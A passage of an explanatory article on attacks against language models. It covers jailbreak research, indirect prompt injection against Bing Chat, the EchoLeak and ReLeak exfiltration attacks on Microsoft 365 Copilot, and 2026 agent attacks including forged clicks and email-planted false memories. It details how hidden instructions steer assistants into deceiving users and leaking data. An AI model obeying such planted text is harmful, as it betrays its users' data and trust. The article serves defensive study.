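# Attacks on general-purpose language models: prompt injection, extraction of training data and coerced harmful actions

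## How general language models work and where they can be attacked

A general-purpose language model is a computer program that continues text. Its maker trains it on a broad collection of writing, and people use the same program to translate, write software, answer medical questions or sort their mail. OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude are well-known examples. An attack on such a model is an input that makes it do something that its maker, its user or the developer of an application built on it did not want. Since 2023, attackers and researchers have hijacked assistants through text hidden in documents, recovered training data from commercial models, and led models to help with harmful acts.

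Suppose a developer sells an assistant that summarises an inbox. The user asks what came in overnight, the software fetches the messages, and a language model writes a short summary. Although the job sounds harmless, the model may well be the same one that other customers use for chemistry or programming.

### Predicting tokens and learning to refuse

A model reads and writes text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. Given a sequence of tokens, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary as the next one. Software picks a token according to those probabilities, adds it to the end and runs the model again. After "The meeting has moved to", the inbox model might give "Thursday" a probability of 0.2 and "giraffe" one very close to zero. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the steps:

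P(x₁, …, xₙ | context) = P(x₁ | context) × P(x₂ | context, x₁) × … × P(xₙ | context, x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

The context is everything the model reads before it answers.

The US standards agency NIST (2025) describes the usual stages of training in its classification of attacks on AI systems. The first stage, pretraining, uses an enormous quantity of raw internet text. The training process adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, so that the token that came next in the text gets a higher probability. The model learns Spanish, organic chemistry and Python without anyone selecting them, because each helps it predict some of the text. Pretraining also causes memorisation, in which the model stores some texts closely enough to reproduce them.

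The later stages of training use far less data, but its quality is much higher. The model first learns from examples of good answers. People then compare pairs of answers, a second model learns to predict their preferences, and reinforcement learning trains the language model to produce answers that the second model scores highly. These stages include refusal training, which teaches the model to decline harmful requests.

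Refusal training shifts a model's probabilities so that it is likely to open with an apology when given a request that the pretrained model would simply have continued. The knowledge needed to answer stays in the parameters. NIST notes that attackers can target later training stages such as this one to re-enable harmful capabilities, and that people who can modify a model's parameters have trained the refusals away. Attackers could not re-enable these capabilities if refusal training had erased them. The last step of a standard model also turns scores into probabilities with a function that never returns exactly zero, so the forbidden answer always keeps some probability.

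### One channel for orders, requests and documents

Several people wrote the text in the inbox assistant's context. The developer wrote the standing instructions, such as a limit of five sentences and a rule about keeping the user's data private. The user typed a request, and strangers wrote the emails.

OpenAI (2025) documents the format of such a context for its gpt-oss models, which anyone can download. Software writes each message as an opening marker, a role label, the text and a closing marker, then joins the messages in sequence. When instructions conflict, the roles rank from highest to lowest authority: system, developer, user, the model's own output and tool results. Emails that the assistant fetches arrive as tool results, so they should have the least authority. But the labels are also tokens, a few among the thousands in a busy inbox, and the model learned to follow the ranking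 in training, with nothing inside it to enforce that ranking.

*Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written by David C and published by Britain's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, compares prompt injection with SQL injection, in which an attacker types text into a web form and the database runs it as a command. Programmers learned to prevent this by sending the command and the data to the database separately, so that it never executes the data. A language model can't separate the two in this way. Inside it, David C writes, "there is only ever 'next token'", and he thinks that nobody may ever fix the vulnerability completely.

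Telling the model to disregard every instruction in an email would not work either, because a useful summary has to report a colleague's request such as "send me the figures by Friday". The model must process the instruction without carrying it out, and only its source distinguishes it from an instruction the user typed.

Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, measured how well models keep track of each message's role. They trained small classifiers, called probes, to identify the role from the model's internal activity. The training text was identical under every label, so the probes could learn only from the labels. The researchers then ran the probes on text whose style and label disagreed. The probes' results followed the style, so text that sounded like a user was classified as the user's even when it was labeled as a tool result. Across 1,000 attempts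 to make an agent leak data, the success rate rose from 2% where this confusion was weakest to 70% where it was strongest.

A second way to test the diagnosis is to build the separation between instructions and data into the model. An ordinary model represents a given token by the same vector wherever it appears. *ASIDE* (Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues, 2025) rotated the vectors of all data tokens by a fixed angle, so that the model represents instructions and data differently from the first layer on. After ordinary training, with no attack examples, average attack success fell from 14.7% to 4.9% on one benchmark of hidden instructions and from 45% to 36% on another. The shared representation is therefore at least part of the cause, but it does not appear to be the whole cause, and the models were small, with at most 13 billion parameters. Other defences leave the model unchanged and limit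 what its output can trigger.

### Outputs nobody can list

A conventional mail filter can produce only a few results, so a tester can check them all. A model with a vocabulary of V tokens can write Vⁿ different sequences of n tokens. Llama 2, which Meta released in 2023, has a vocabulary of 32,000, and token numbers in OpenAI's format go up to just over 200,000. At V = 200,000, a summary of 100 tokens (one short paragraph) has 200,000¹⁰⁰ possible forms, or about 10⁵³⁰. Nearly all of these are gibberish, but there are still far too many readable ones to inspect. The same calculation applies to the inputs people can type. Testers can therefore try only a sample of inputs, and an attacker needs to find just one that works among those they missed.

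Before ChatGPT's release, Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues at Anthropic (2022) pointed out in *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* that a model's average error in predicting text falls smoothly and predictably as developers add data, parameters and computing power. Specific abilities, however, appear without warning. On three-digit addition, versions of GPT-3 with fewer than 6 billion parameters were right less than 1% of the time. The version with 13 billion parameters was right 8% of the time, and the full model, with 175 billion, was right 80% of the time.

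They also argued that because a model accepts open-ended input, some of its abilities stay unknown even to its maker until somebody happens to type a request that reveals them. Their example was *AI Dungeon*, a fantasy role-playing game whose developer had adapted GPT-3 for the purpose. Players found that they could steer it to any topic with the right inputs, because the game still contained the whole general model. An inbox assistant also contains the whole model, and an instruction to only summarise is one more piece of text in its context.

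### Why refusal gives way

The standard explanation for the failure of refusal training dates from July 2023, when Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023), in *Jailbroken*, proposed two causes.

*Jailbroken: How Does LLM Safety Training Fail?* names competing objectives as one of these weaknesses. Developers train a model to continue text plausibly, to follow instructions and to be safe, and these goals can conflict. The conflict appears in the training target of InstructGPT, the OpenAI model whose method GPT-4 inherited. That target rewards preferred answers, but it also penalises drift from the earlier model and includes a term for predicting the original pretraining text. An attacker can therefore word a request so that refusing it would mean continuing the text implausibly or disobeying an instruction, and the model sometimes complies.

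The other cause, mismatched generalisation, arises because pretraining uses more data and covers far more kinds of text than safety training does. A model can therefore understand and answer requests in forms that it never learned to refuse.

Wei and colleagues built attacks from these two ideas and tested them, along with some existing attacks, on GPT-4, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude v1.3. They started with 32 harmful requests from the companies' own safety testing. When asked plainly, GPT-4 answered 3% of them and Claude answered none. The best single method raised these rates to 94% and 84% respectively, and each model answered every request under at least one of 28 methods. Control experiments support the explanation. When the researchers kept a harmful request but changed the wording meant to create the conflict, GPT-4's compliance rate fell from 22% to 6% for one technique and from 25% to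 zero for another.

Wei and colleagues found that Claude v1.3 resisted one popular family of attacks completely, apparently because it had been trained against them, but every request still got through by some other route. They also found that GPT-3.5 Turbo withstood certain attacks only because, unlike GPT-4, it could not understand the input. More capable models were thus open to new attacks, much as Ganguli and colleagues would have predicted. Wei and colleagues concluded that scale alone would not fix either cause and that safety mechanisms must be as sophisticated as the model they protect. This also applies to a safety classifier, a separate model that screens inputs and outputs. If it is weaker than the model it protects, it may let through content it cannot understand.

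Wei and colleagues could not see inside GPT-4 or Claude, so they could confirm their account only indirectly. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) still calls the reasons for such failures insufficiently understood and treats the two causes as a prominent hypothesis. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) reports new support for mismatched generalisation, from a model that could resist certain techniques individually but not in combination.

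The success rates of old attacks have changed a great deal. Ye and colleagues tested six OpenAI models, most of them released in 2025, on 313 harmful requests. Plain requests and standard jailbreaks succeeded between 0% and 4% of the time. A new method succeeded 17% to 52% of the time against the GPT-5 family and more than 80% of the time against the other three models. They think current models have largely memorised what known attacks look like. This fits the older diagnosis, and it means that a low attack success rate on a fixed list of published attacks is weak evidence of safety. An adaptive attack, which the attacker adjusts to the particular model or defence, is a better test.

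### Who attacks, and through which channel

The attacks fall into three classes, which differ in who stands to lose.

| Attack | Who attacks | Channel | Gain and harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | Usually a third party with no access to the assistant | Material the model reads for its user, such as an email or web page | The attacker steers the assistant's output or tools; the user loses data, money or control |
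| Extraction of training data | Anyone who can query the model | The attacker's own requests | The attacker obtains memorised text; the harm falls on the people or authors it came from |
| Coerced harmful action | The user | The user's own requests, often with a jailbreak | The user gets help the model's maker forbids; the harm falls mostly on outsiders |

A jailbreak is user input that gets a model to do something it was trained to refuse. People often use the term interchangeably with prompt injection, and Willison (2024), who coined the latter term, has criticized them for it. By his definitions, reproduced in maxime.sh's *Prompt Injection versus Jailbreaking Definitions*, prompt injection requires an application that combines a developer's trusted text with someone else's untrusted text, while jailbreaking is an attempt to subvert the safety filters built into the model. Usage still varies,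 and NIST calls it "direct" prompt injection when a user overrides the developer's instructions. It reserves "indirect prompt injection" for instructions planted in material that the model takes in from elsewhere, such as emails.

The distinction between jailbreaks and indirect injections matters in practice because refusal training targets only jailbreaks. A user attempting a jailbreak works against the developer's rules, usually by requesting something the model has learned to treat as harmful. In an indirect injection, the user is the victim, and the coerced action may be as ordinary as forwarding an email. A model that refused every dangerous question could still forward a confidential message to the wrong person, because nothing about forwarding a message looks forbidden.

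Security researchers make such differences explicit in a threat model, a statement of what they assume the attacker knows, controls and wants. A threat model for the inbox assistant might assume an attacker who can send the user email, cannot see the developer's instructions or the assistant's replies, and wants a confidential document. NIST's scheme sorts these assumptions by the attacker's access. An attacker may be able to send queries, or may control documents or pages that the model will read, part of the training data, or the model's parameters. Refusals offer little protection against an attacker who controls the parameters.

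### Attack goals beyond harmful text

Early research on attacks focused on making models write forbidden things. In *Coercing LLMs to do and reveal (almost) anything*, Geiping, Shu and colleagues (2024) argued that this focus was too narrow, and asked whether a language model can be constrained at all when users can type freely. Their survey covers attacks that make a model reveal the developer's hidden instructions, give users false links or instructions, run endlessly to exhaust the provider's hardware, or escape the control of the surrounding program.

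They tested these goals mainly on a small open model, the 7-billion-parameter chat version of Llama 2. They had full access to its parameters and used a program that searched automatically for inputs producing a chosen output. In one test, the target was neutral, a fixed string of random digits. The model's normal probability of answering with that string was practically zero, but under attack it gave the string every time. This suggests that an attacker can choose the output more or less at will. The survey also cites a 2023 theorem by Wolf and colleagues that, under certain assumptions, every behaviour to which a model gives a probability above zero has a prompt that brings it out, if prompts can be long enough.

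The abstract of *Coercing LLMs to do and reveal (almost) anything* traces many of the attacks to pretraining on computer code, and others to "glitch" tokens, vocabulary entries that rarely appeared in the training data. Text that resembles code can make a model carry out a program instead of conversing. Glitch tokens are straightforward to remove, but code is harder to remove because customers want models that can program. The paper's results also suggest that removing code would not be enough. When the researchers barred code-like tokens from the search for attack text, one type of attack became harder but still succeeded, so code seems to make attacks easier but is probably not necessary for them.

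The findings date from early 2024 and come from small models, and the search requires access to the model's parameters. Attacks found on open models can transfer to closed ones, but Geiping and colleagues did not test this on any commercial system. Some of their attempts failed, including one to make the model's internal numbers overflow.

Attacks on language models matter outside the laboratory because models can be connected to tools, software that acts on their output. A model with tools is called an agent and can send email, run code or click in a browser. If an email assistant can only display text, a hijacked summary misleads one reader. If it can also send and delete mail, a malicious email could make it copy the whole inbox to the sender and then delete the evidence, as Geiping and colleagues describe. David C's general rule is that developers should expect, in the worst case, whatever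 damage an attacker could do with direct access to the same tools.

*A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) reviews 116 papers on what else changes when a chatbot becomes an agent. An agent can cause harm through a series of steps that are each permitted, such as a mail assistant reading, sending and deleting emails, so checking each action separately may not reveal a problem. Memory can also delay the harm. If the assistant keeps notes between sessions, an email it reads in May can alter what it does in June, when nobody would think to look at that email. Chu sorted the papers without a second reader to check the categories, so the survey's counts of neglected topics are rough. The points about permitted steps and memory don't depend on those counts, because they follow from how agents are built.

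### Many attempts

An attack that fails 99 times in 100 is still worth trying if failure costs nothing. Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability p and the attempts are independent. The probability of at least one success in k attempts is then

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

If each attempt independently has a 1% chance of success, an attacker has a 9.6% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts, 63% in 100 and 95% in 300. A defence that cuts the chance per attempt tenfold, to 0.1%, lowers the chance over 100 attempts to 9.5%, but an attacker who makes 3,000 attempts still has a 95% chance.

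An attack success rate therefore means little unless it is clear what was counted. It may be the share of single attempts that work, or the share of test scenarios in which at least one attempt works. The second can be close to 100% even when the first is low.

Real attempts are seldom independent. Wei and colleagues ran their three strongest methods on a further 317 requests, which allows a rough check. Against GPT-4, the methods succeeded on 93%, 86% and 86% of requests. If their failures had been unrelated, at least one method would have worked on 99.9% of requests. The measured figure was 96%, so all three methods tended to fail on some of the same requests. Against Claude v1.3, where one of the methods never worked, the expected figure under independence was 98.6% and the measured figure was 99%. An adaptive attacker, who learns from each failure, can also succeed more often than the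 formula predicts, because p rises over successive attempts.

Defenders have some influence over k, the number of attempts an attacker makes. A provider can limit how often one account may try, though an attacker with many accounts can get around the limit. David C expects that attackers will usually have to refine an attack before it works. He advises developers to log the model's inputs, outputs and tool calls, because a run of failed calls may be the first sign of an attack.

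## Hidden instructions in Microsoft's assistants: Bing Chat in 2023 and 365 Copilot in 2025

On 11 September 2022, more than two months before ChatGPT appeared, Riley Goodside posted some experiments with GPT-3, the model that OpenAI then sold to software developers. He asked it to translate a sentence from English to French. The sentence was an order to drop the translation and print a taunt, and GPT-3 printed the taunt. Goodside then warned the model that the text might contain tricks and told it to keep translating regardless, but it printed the taunt again.

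### How the attack got its name

The next day Willison (2022), in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*, argued that this was a security flaw and proposed calling it prompt injection. Developers were building products by writing an instruction, adding a customer's text to the end and sending both to GPT-3 as one string, so a customer could write instructions too. In Willison's test, GPT-3 printed a translation prompt in full. Such a leak would matter to any startup whose product was mostly a well-written prompt.

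On 15 September, a recruitment startup released a Twitter bot that used GPT-3 to answer anyone who mentioned remote work. Users made it repeat nonsense words and disclose its instructions, which told it to be positive about remote work. One user got it to announce that "we will overthrow the president" if he did not support remote work.

People proposed fixes just as quickly. Goodside put the customer's text inside quotation marks in a fixed data format, but Brian Mastenbrook found a text that bypassed this. Others suggested using a second prompt to ask the model whether an attack had taken place. Marco Buono then wrote an input that contained instructions for both the detector and the translator, and the detector reported no attack. Four days after naming the problem, Willison wrote in *I don’t know how to solve prompt injection* (2022) that he knew how to prevent SQL injection and many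 other exploits but had no reliable way to prevent prompt injection.

Fábio Perez and Ian Ribeiro studied the weakness the same year in *Ignore Previous Prompt*, a paper for a workshop at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS. According to *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023), some of their prompts replaced an application's intended task, and others made it print its hidden instructions. Both kinds worked on GPT-3 and on applications built with it.

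### Where the SQL comparison breaks down

Willison chose the name "prompt injection" because the flaw resembled SQL injection, and he hoped it could be fixed the same way, with one field for the instruction and others for the data. Niel Thiart pointed him to an OpenAI editing model that already had separate fields, but injections still worked when placed in the data field. In April 2023 Willison added a note to his post saying that the idea now looked "extremely difficult, if not impossible" on the current architecture of language models.

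David C goes further and calls the comparison with SQL injection dangerous. Many of the security professionals he talks to assume that the two flaws are alike. SQL injection can be fully fixed, and a team that expects the same of prompt injection may neglect to limit the damage a successful attack can do. He prefers to compare a language model to a "confused deputy", a program that an attacker tricks into using permissions the attacker lacks. Programmers can fix an ordinary confused deputy, but he thinks a language model is "inherently confusable", so an organisation that can't accept the remaining risk should perhaps not use one for the job.

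He also fears a wave of breaches like the one SQL injection caused, now that companies are adding language models to most of their applications. Researchers first described SQL injection in the 1990s, but attacks peaked around 2010, when SQL was already a core part of many websites. Better defaults made the flaw rare only after a decade of break-ins and leaks.

Willison and David C disagree less than they appear to, since by April 2023 Willison had largely given up on a fix like the one for SQL injection. The comparison with SQL injection explains well how developers create the flaw, by joining trusted and untrusted text, but it is little help in dealing with it.

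### Bing Chat and the invisible part of a web page

The early attackers typed into the application themselves, so the damage was mostly limited to their own session. Greshake and colleagues, researchers in Germany, studied attacks in which the person typing was the victim. Their main live target was Bing Chat, an assistant running on OpenAI's GPT-4 that Microsoft had added to its search engine in 2023. Users of Microsoft's Edge browser could open it in a sidebar and let it read the page they were looking at.

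An attacker hides instructions on a web page, for example in a comment in the page's code. When a visitor asks the sidebar about the page, the page's text, including the hidden part, enters the model's context along with the question, and the model follows the hidden instructions. The attacker never interacts with the assistant directly and need not know who the visitor is. Greshake and colleagues called this indirect prompt injection and listed other ways to deliver the text, including emails, code libraries, and snippets that a user copies from a website and pastes into a chatbot.

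Bing Chat filtered what users typed and ended the session if it detected a jailbreak, but the same kind of text in a web page reached the model and worked. If the answer clearly broke the rules, a filter deleted it partway through, yet the model kept its altered role in the next answer. In most tests, the hidden instructions remained in effect for the whole conversation.

Greshake and colleagues sorted the possible harms into six kinds, adapting existing classifications of cyber threats, and demonstrated attacks of each kind.

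| Harm | Examples from the tests | System tested |
|---|---|---|
| Information gathering | Coaxing a user into giving their real name, then passing it to the attacker | Bing Chat and a simulated assistant |
| Fraud | A false gift-card prize that leads to a request for account details | Bing Chat |
| Malware | Malicious links presented as browser updates; an email that spreads itself | Bing Chat for the links, a simulated assistant for the email |
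| Intrusion | Fetching fresh orders from the attacker's server; storing the injection in memory | Simulated assistant |
| Manipulated content | Wrong summaries; hiding a newspaper; denying that Einstein won a Nobel Prize | Bing Chat |
| Loss of service | Long background tasks that leave the user without an answer | Bing Chat |

The information-gathering test was based on the threat of a government trying to identify journalists or whistleblowers. A researcher played the user and asked Bing Chat about the next day's weather. It answered, asked about plans for tomorrow, learned that the user was a journalist and asked whether they wrote under their real name. Once it had a name, it offered a link to an exclusive online community, with an access code made from the name. The hidden instructions were to be persuasive without arousing suspicion. They included no topic or technique, so the model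 came up with the small talk itself. This fits the pattern of attackers using abilities that a model already has from general-purpose training, since nobody had to build a tool for deceiving journalists.

To test harms that needed more tools, the researchers built mock assistants on OpenAI models, with access to search, email, an address book and a memory. The tools returned prepared content and could not reach any real system. One test used a computer worm written in ordinary English. An incoming email made the assistant look up the user's contacts and forward the email to them, so that other assistants could read it and do the same. In another test, the assistant saved part of the attack in its notes. After the researchers reset it, it behaved normally until the user asked it to recall the previous conversation, which made it read the instructions again.

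The paper gives no success rates, because measuring them in open-ended conversations would have taken repeated trials with many users and topics. Greshake and colleagues report that their injections often worked on the first draft, and they left the spelling mistakes in to show how little skill this took. They tested the Bing sidebar on local files to avoid planting injections on the public web. The tests therefore show that Bing Chat followed instructions in a page once the page was in its context, but not how often an attacker could get such a page to a user through search. Their injections into GitHub Copilot, which suggests code to programmers, were much less effective inside larger programs.

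They also foresaw that a weak filtering model might miss an encoded injection, while one capable of decoding it could follow it, as Buono's example had suggested in 2022. In one test, Bing Chat decoded a scrambled instruction and followed it.

The researchers disclosed their findings to Microsoft and OpenAI, and the paper mentions no reply from either company. They called it a grey area whether this was a new vulnerability, since it was already well known that prompts could steer these models. Two years later, Microsoft (2025) published an account of its defences that cites their paper and calls indirect prompt injection an "inherent risk" of modern language models. The company treats an injection as a vulnerability only if it affects security, for example by leaking data or causing an action the user did not intend. The false summaries from Bing Chat might not have counted as a vulnerability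 under that rule.

### EchoLeak

Microsoft 365 Copilot is an assistant inside Word, Excel, Outlook, PowerPoint and Teams. It searches the user's emails, files and chats for passages relevant to a request and adds them to the model's context, a design called retrieval-augmented generation. Greshake and colleagues had mentioned it as an early example of software that processes messages automatically, but could not test it because they had no access.

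Researchers at the security startup Aim Security spent about three months working out how Copilot functioned. In January 2025 they reported a way to steal data from it that did not require the victim to open the attacker's message or click on anything. *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (Ravia, 2025) later described this "zero-click" attack.

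An outsider sends the target an innocent-looking email that contains instructions for Copilot. Copilot takes the email into its context alongside the user's own material. It follows the instructions and picks out sensitive information from what it can read. According to Goldman (2025), in *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked*, Copilot also hides where the instructions came from, so the user can't trace what happened.

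The attacker still has to get the information out of the company. Willison (2025) called EchoLeak an extended version of an attack already known from a dozen products, in which the model writes the stolen data into a web address on the attacker's server. In the simple version, the user has to click the link. Microsoft's account of its defences explains that an attacker can avoid this step by using the address for an image. The user's browser then contacts the server to fetch the image, sending the data in the request, and the user sees at most an odd picture.

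Aim named the technique "LLM scope violation" because the model exposes data to someone who should not have access to it. It is also an example of David C's confusable deputy. The employee was allowed to read the files, and Copilot had the employee's permission to read them. The outsider had no such right, but could influence Copilot by sending an email.

### How serious it was, and whether anyone was hurt

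The public catalogue of software flaws lists EchoLeak as CVE-2025-32711. In GCVE's copy of the entry (2025), Microsoft rates its severity 9.3 out of 10 (critical) and NIST rates it 7.5 (high). Both agree that an attacker could work over the network, needed no account and no action by the user, and could expose highly confidential data.

The scores differ because Microsoft judged that the flaw affected more than the component that contained it, and that an attacker could also tamper with data to a limited extent. NIST accepted neither point. Under the standard scoring formula, the first judgement alone raises the score from 7.5 to 8.6, and the second raises it to 9.3. Most of the gap therefore comes from disagreement about whether the attack crosses a security boundary, which is hard to settle for a system that puts everyone's text in one context.

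Microsoft took about five months to fix the flaw. Adir Gruss, Aim's co-founder, told Goldman that Microsoft attempted a fix in April 2025 but found more problems in May. Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot* dates the final patch to May. Aim and Microsoft made the flaw public on 11 June. Gruss said five months was very long for such a fix, partly because it took time to find the right teams at Microsoft and explain a new kind of vulnerability to them. Customers didn't have to install anything because Copilot runs on Microsoft's servers.

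EchoLeak was a serious flaw, but no customer appears to have lost data. Microsoft said that Aim had reported the problem before it affected anyone, and its disclosure stated that nobody had exploited the flaw in the wild, according to SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration*. The US cybersecurity agency CISA also entered "none" under exploitation three days after publication. Outsiders can't check this thoroughly because Microsoft hosts the service and holds its logs, but nothing in the public record contradicts it.

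### The same weakness with more within reach

| | Bing Chat, 2023 | 365 Copilot, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Private data within reach | The open page and whatever the user typed | The user's emails, files and chats |
| Source of the hidden text | A web page the user visited | An email from any outsider |
| What the user had to do | Open the page and use the assistant; for data theft, also reveal something | Nothing with the email |
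| Way out for the data | A link or a search request | A web address containing the data, with no click needed |

In both cases the model treated a stranger's text as instructions. Bing Chat had little information about its user, so an attacker who wanted the user's name had to make the assistant ask for it, and an alert user could have refused. Copilot had the same basic weakness, but Microsoft had given it access to far more data, including confidential material, so the attack no longer depended on the victim's judgement.

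Microsoft distinguishes defences that lower the odds of an attack from those that rule out a particular result. Spotlighting and Prompt Shields are both of the first kind. With Spotlighting, Microsoft marks or encodes outside text and tells the model not to obey anything in it. Prompt Shields is a classifier trained on known injection techniques. David C is wary of filters that block known bad phrases, because an attacker can always rephrase.

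The firmer defences are in the ordinary software around the model. After the researcher Johann Rehberger reported a flaw that let data leak out through images, Microsoft blocked that route, even for cases where the model followed the attacker's instructions. Administrators can also bar Copilot from files with certain labels. In Outlook, Copilot can draft an email, but the user has to approve and send it. Microsoft says its approach does not depend on blocking every injection. Its separate guidance for developers, as Microsoft summarises it, advises them to assume that such attacks are "inevitable".

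This strategy is reasonable, but it requires Microsoft to find every way data can leave. Gruss said that the company had tried and failed to block EchoLeak at several points along the chain, because the system was so unpredictable and offered so many openings. In June 2026 The Next Web reported on SearchLeak, in which a single click on a genuine Microsoft link could have exposed emails, calendar entries and files. On 3 December 2026 the team behind EchoLeak, now at Cato AI Labs, published three more zero-click attacks on 365 Copilot, described in *ReLeak* (Simonovich, 2026).

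All three ReLeak attacks start with an email that sits in the inbox until the user asks Copilot for something. The data then leave through an image address, a link to a saved file, or code that Copilot runs. AIAIAI.FYI's *Cato AI Labs details three ReLeak zero-click attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2026) notes that Microsoft's documentation described a block on outgoing traffic from the environment where such code runs, and that the block failed. Microsoft closed the three routes on 17 September, 11 November and 15 November. Each patch did what Microsoft said it did, but none changed how the model reads an email. Cato knows of no real attacks that used these routes. *An Unread Email Could Turn Microsoft 365 Copilot Into a Data Thief* (Faisal, 2026) quotes the researchers as saying that "too little progress has been made". Cato sells AI security products and has an interest in saying so,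 but three working attacks on a product that Microsoft had already repaired are good evidence for the claim.

### Private data, untrusted content and a way out

Five days after EchoLeak was published, Willison (2025) described the conditions that make this kind of theft possible in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*. An assistant is exposed if it has access to private data, reads content where an attacker can place instructions, and can send data to the outside world. Removing any one of these conditions prevents the theft, even if the model would still follow hidden instructions.

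An email assistant already meets two of the conditions, because an inbox is private and any stranger can write to it. The only one left to remove is a way to send data out, and vendors usually fix reported attacks by blocking the route the attacker used. Willison lists 14 such attacks between April 2023 and February 2025, on products from OpenAI, Google, Amazon, Anthropic and others, and says the vendors fixed nearly all of them promptly. But almost anything that makes a request to another computer can send data out, including a picture or a link. Microsoft adds that even observing whether an assistant used a certain tool gives an attacker one bit of information.

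Users who assemble their own agents may have no vendor to block the route by which data could leak. The Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting language models to tools, lets people combine tools from different makers. Each tool may be safe by itself, but one might read private files and another fetch web pages. A single tool for the code-hosting site GitHub met all the conditions, because it could read public comments from strangers, open private code and publish changes that anyone could see.

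Willison is suspicious of products that claim to catch 95% of attacks, which he considers a failing grade in web security. He has good reason, because attackers can try repeatedly. If each malicious email has an independent 5% chance of getting past a filter, an attacker who sends 20 has a 64% chance that at least one gets through. Removing a condition is better because it works no matter how many emails arrive, but only if the condition is removed completely.

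The rule concerns theft, but Greshake and colleagues had listed many other harms. An assistant with no private data and no way to send anything out can still give its user a false summary or recommend a fraudulent website. In a more recent example, reported by Constantin (2026) in *Microsoft Copilot’s ‘Word worm’ still works 144 days after disclosure*, hidden instructions in a Word document made 365 Copilot alter the figures in a report and copy the instructions into the finished file, from which they could spread to the next document. Microsoft had issued two fixes, but the underlying flaw remained. The attack resembles the email worm that Greshake and colleagues had simulated in 2023, and it does its damage without sending any data to the attacker.

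A stricter rule, which David C takes from an exchange between Willison and Baibhav Bista, would cover these cases better. When a model processes text from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's. After reading a stranger's email, Copilot could then do only what the stranger could do, so it could not open the company's files. This would have stopped EchoLeak, but it would also stop an employee from using Copilot to find the contract that a customer's email refers to, which is the sort of task companies buy the product for. Designs such as CaMeL try to recover some of that usefulness by controlling where data from each source may go.

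## Four attacks on AI agents published in July 2026

By the summer of 2026, people were giving agents memory that lasted from day to day and control of browsers already logged in to their accounts, neither of which Bing Chat had in 2023. In *AI agent security*, published by The Next Web on 20 July, Constantin (2026) reported that four research teams had broken AI agents in four different ways in about ten days, and that the underlying flaw was the same each time.

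Three of the four studies behind the article involved attacks. One team used a browser extension to start tasks in Anthropic's Claude for Chrome, and another used email to plant false memories in AI personal assistants. In the third study, which matches the article's "cheap backdoor", a researcher retrained a downloadable model. The fourth counted changes to the software that connects chatbots to other apps.

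### A forged click in Claude for Chrome

Claude for Chrome is a browser extension that reads web pages and acts on them for its user. Anthropic offers it as a beta to every paying subscriber. Once a user logs in to Gmail, the browser stays logged in, so an agent inside it can act as the user without a password. Browsers normally stop one website's scripts from reading another site, but an agent that works in both can carry information between them. IANS's *Unpatched Claude for Chrome Flaw Could Give Attackers Access to Gmail, Calendar* (2026) warns that this can make such agents a path to sensitive company data.

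Anthropic's Claude for Chrome extension contains nine ready-made tasks, which a user can start by clicking a button on claude.ai. Three of them read the user's Gmail, latest Google document or calendar. The security firm Manifold found that the extension never checked whether a person had made the click, so another extension could forge one. Manifold got Claude for Chrome to accept a forged click, according to The Hacker News (2026), which also inspected the code and confirmed that the check was missing. The article mentions no theft from a real user.

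An attacker would first need a foothold in the browser. Constantin writes that any extension a user installs could provide one, but according to The Hacker News the extension must be able to run scripts on claude.ai. By default, Claude asks the user to approve the task before it reads anything. Manifold rates the flaw 7.7 out of 10 in that mode and 9.6 if the user has turned on "Act without asking", because the task then runs silently. In either mode, the attacker can only choose among the nine tasks, not write new instructions.

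Anthropic had restricted outside callers to the nine tasks in May in response to a flaw known as ClaudeBleed, which another security firm, LayerX, had demonstrated in late April. The flaw let an extension with no special permissions send Claude its own instructions. Manifold reported the forged click on 21 May. Anthropic acknowledged the report the next day and then closed it, because it was already tracking the underlying problem under ClaudeBleed, which it said "remains open pending a complete fix". By 9 June it had marked the ClaudeBleed report as resolved. On 7 July, eight releases after the version Manifold first tested, the affected code had not changed, and on 14 July there was still no patch.

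Manifold also found that the extension's side panel could start in the unattended mode without asking for consent. Anthropic closed this report too, arguing that only the extension can open the panel that way, and only for tasks the user has already told it to run unattended. This is true for now, but the defence is fragile because the forged click got past a similar assumption, that only the user could produce a click.

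Other browser agents were also vulnerable. *Yet another research breaks the hype bubble for AI browsers* (Priyadarshini, 2026) reported in early July that researchers had tested seven popular AI browsers and found four that an attacker could trick into handing over personal data. At the Black Hat security conference that summer, researchers presented PleaseFix, a class of attacks on five browser agents. According to the Cloud Security Alliance, asking Claude in Chrome to summarize an inbox was enough for the attack to send out Gmail data and share the user's Google Drive. In September, *BragJack Shows How Malicious Extensions Can Hijack AI Browser Agents* (Ofonagoro, 2026) listed Claude in Chrome among five products whose agents a malicious extension could manipulate, so extensions could still be used to attack it whether or not Anthropic had fixed the forged click by then.

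### A false memory from one email

A hidden instruction can outlast the conversation in which the agent read it if the agent saves it to memory. Personal agents such as OpenClaw keep and edit notes about the user's preferences and past tasks, and the software loads some of these notes into the context for later tasks.

If the agent copies a sentence from an email into its notes, it reads that sentence the next day as part of its record of the user. Unless the software also records the source, nothing shows that a stranger wrote the sentence. Greshake and colleagues' simulated assistant reread its stored injection only when asked to, but a personal agent loads its notes automatically.

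*When Claws Remember but Do Not Tell* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack called MemGhost that needs only one email. The attacker knows that the victim uses a personal agent, but not which language model runs it, what its notes contain or when it will read the email, and gets no feedback. The agent can read mail and update its own memory, either when the user asks for something or on a schedule while the user is away.

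For the attack to succeed, the agent has to store the false fact or preference, give the user no sign of having done so, and act on it in a later session. The probability of success is therefore a product:

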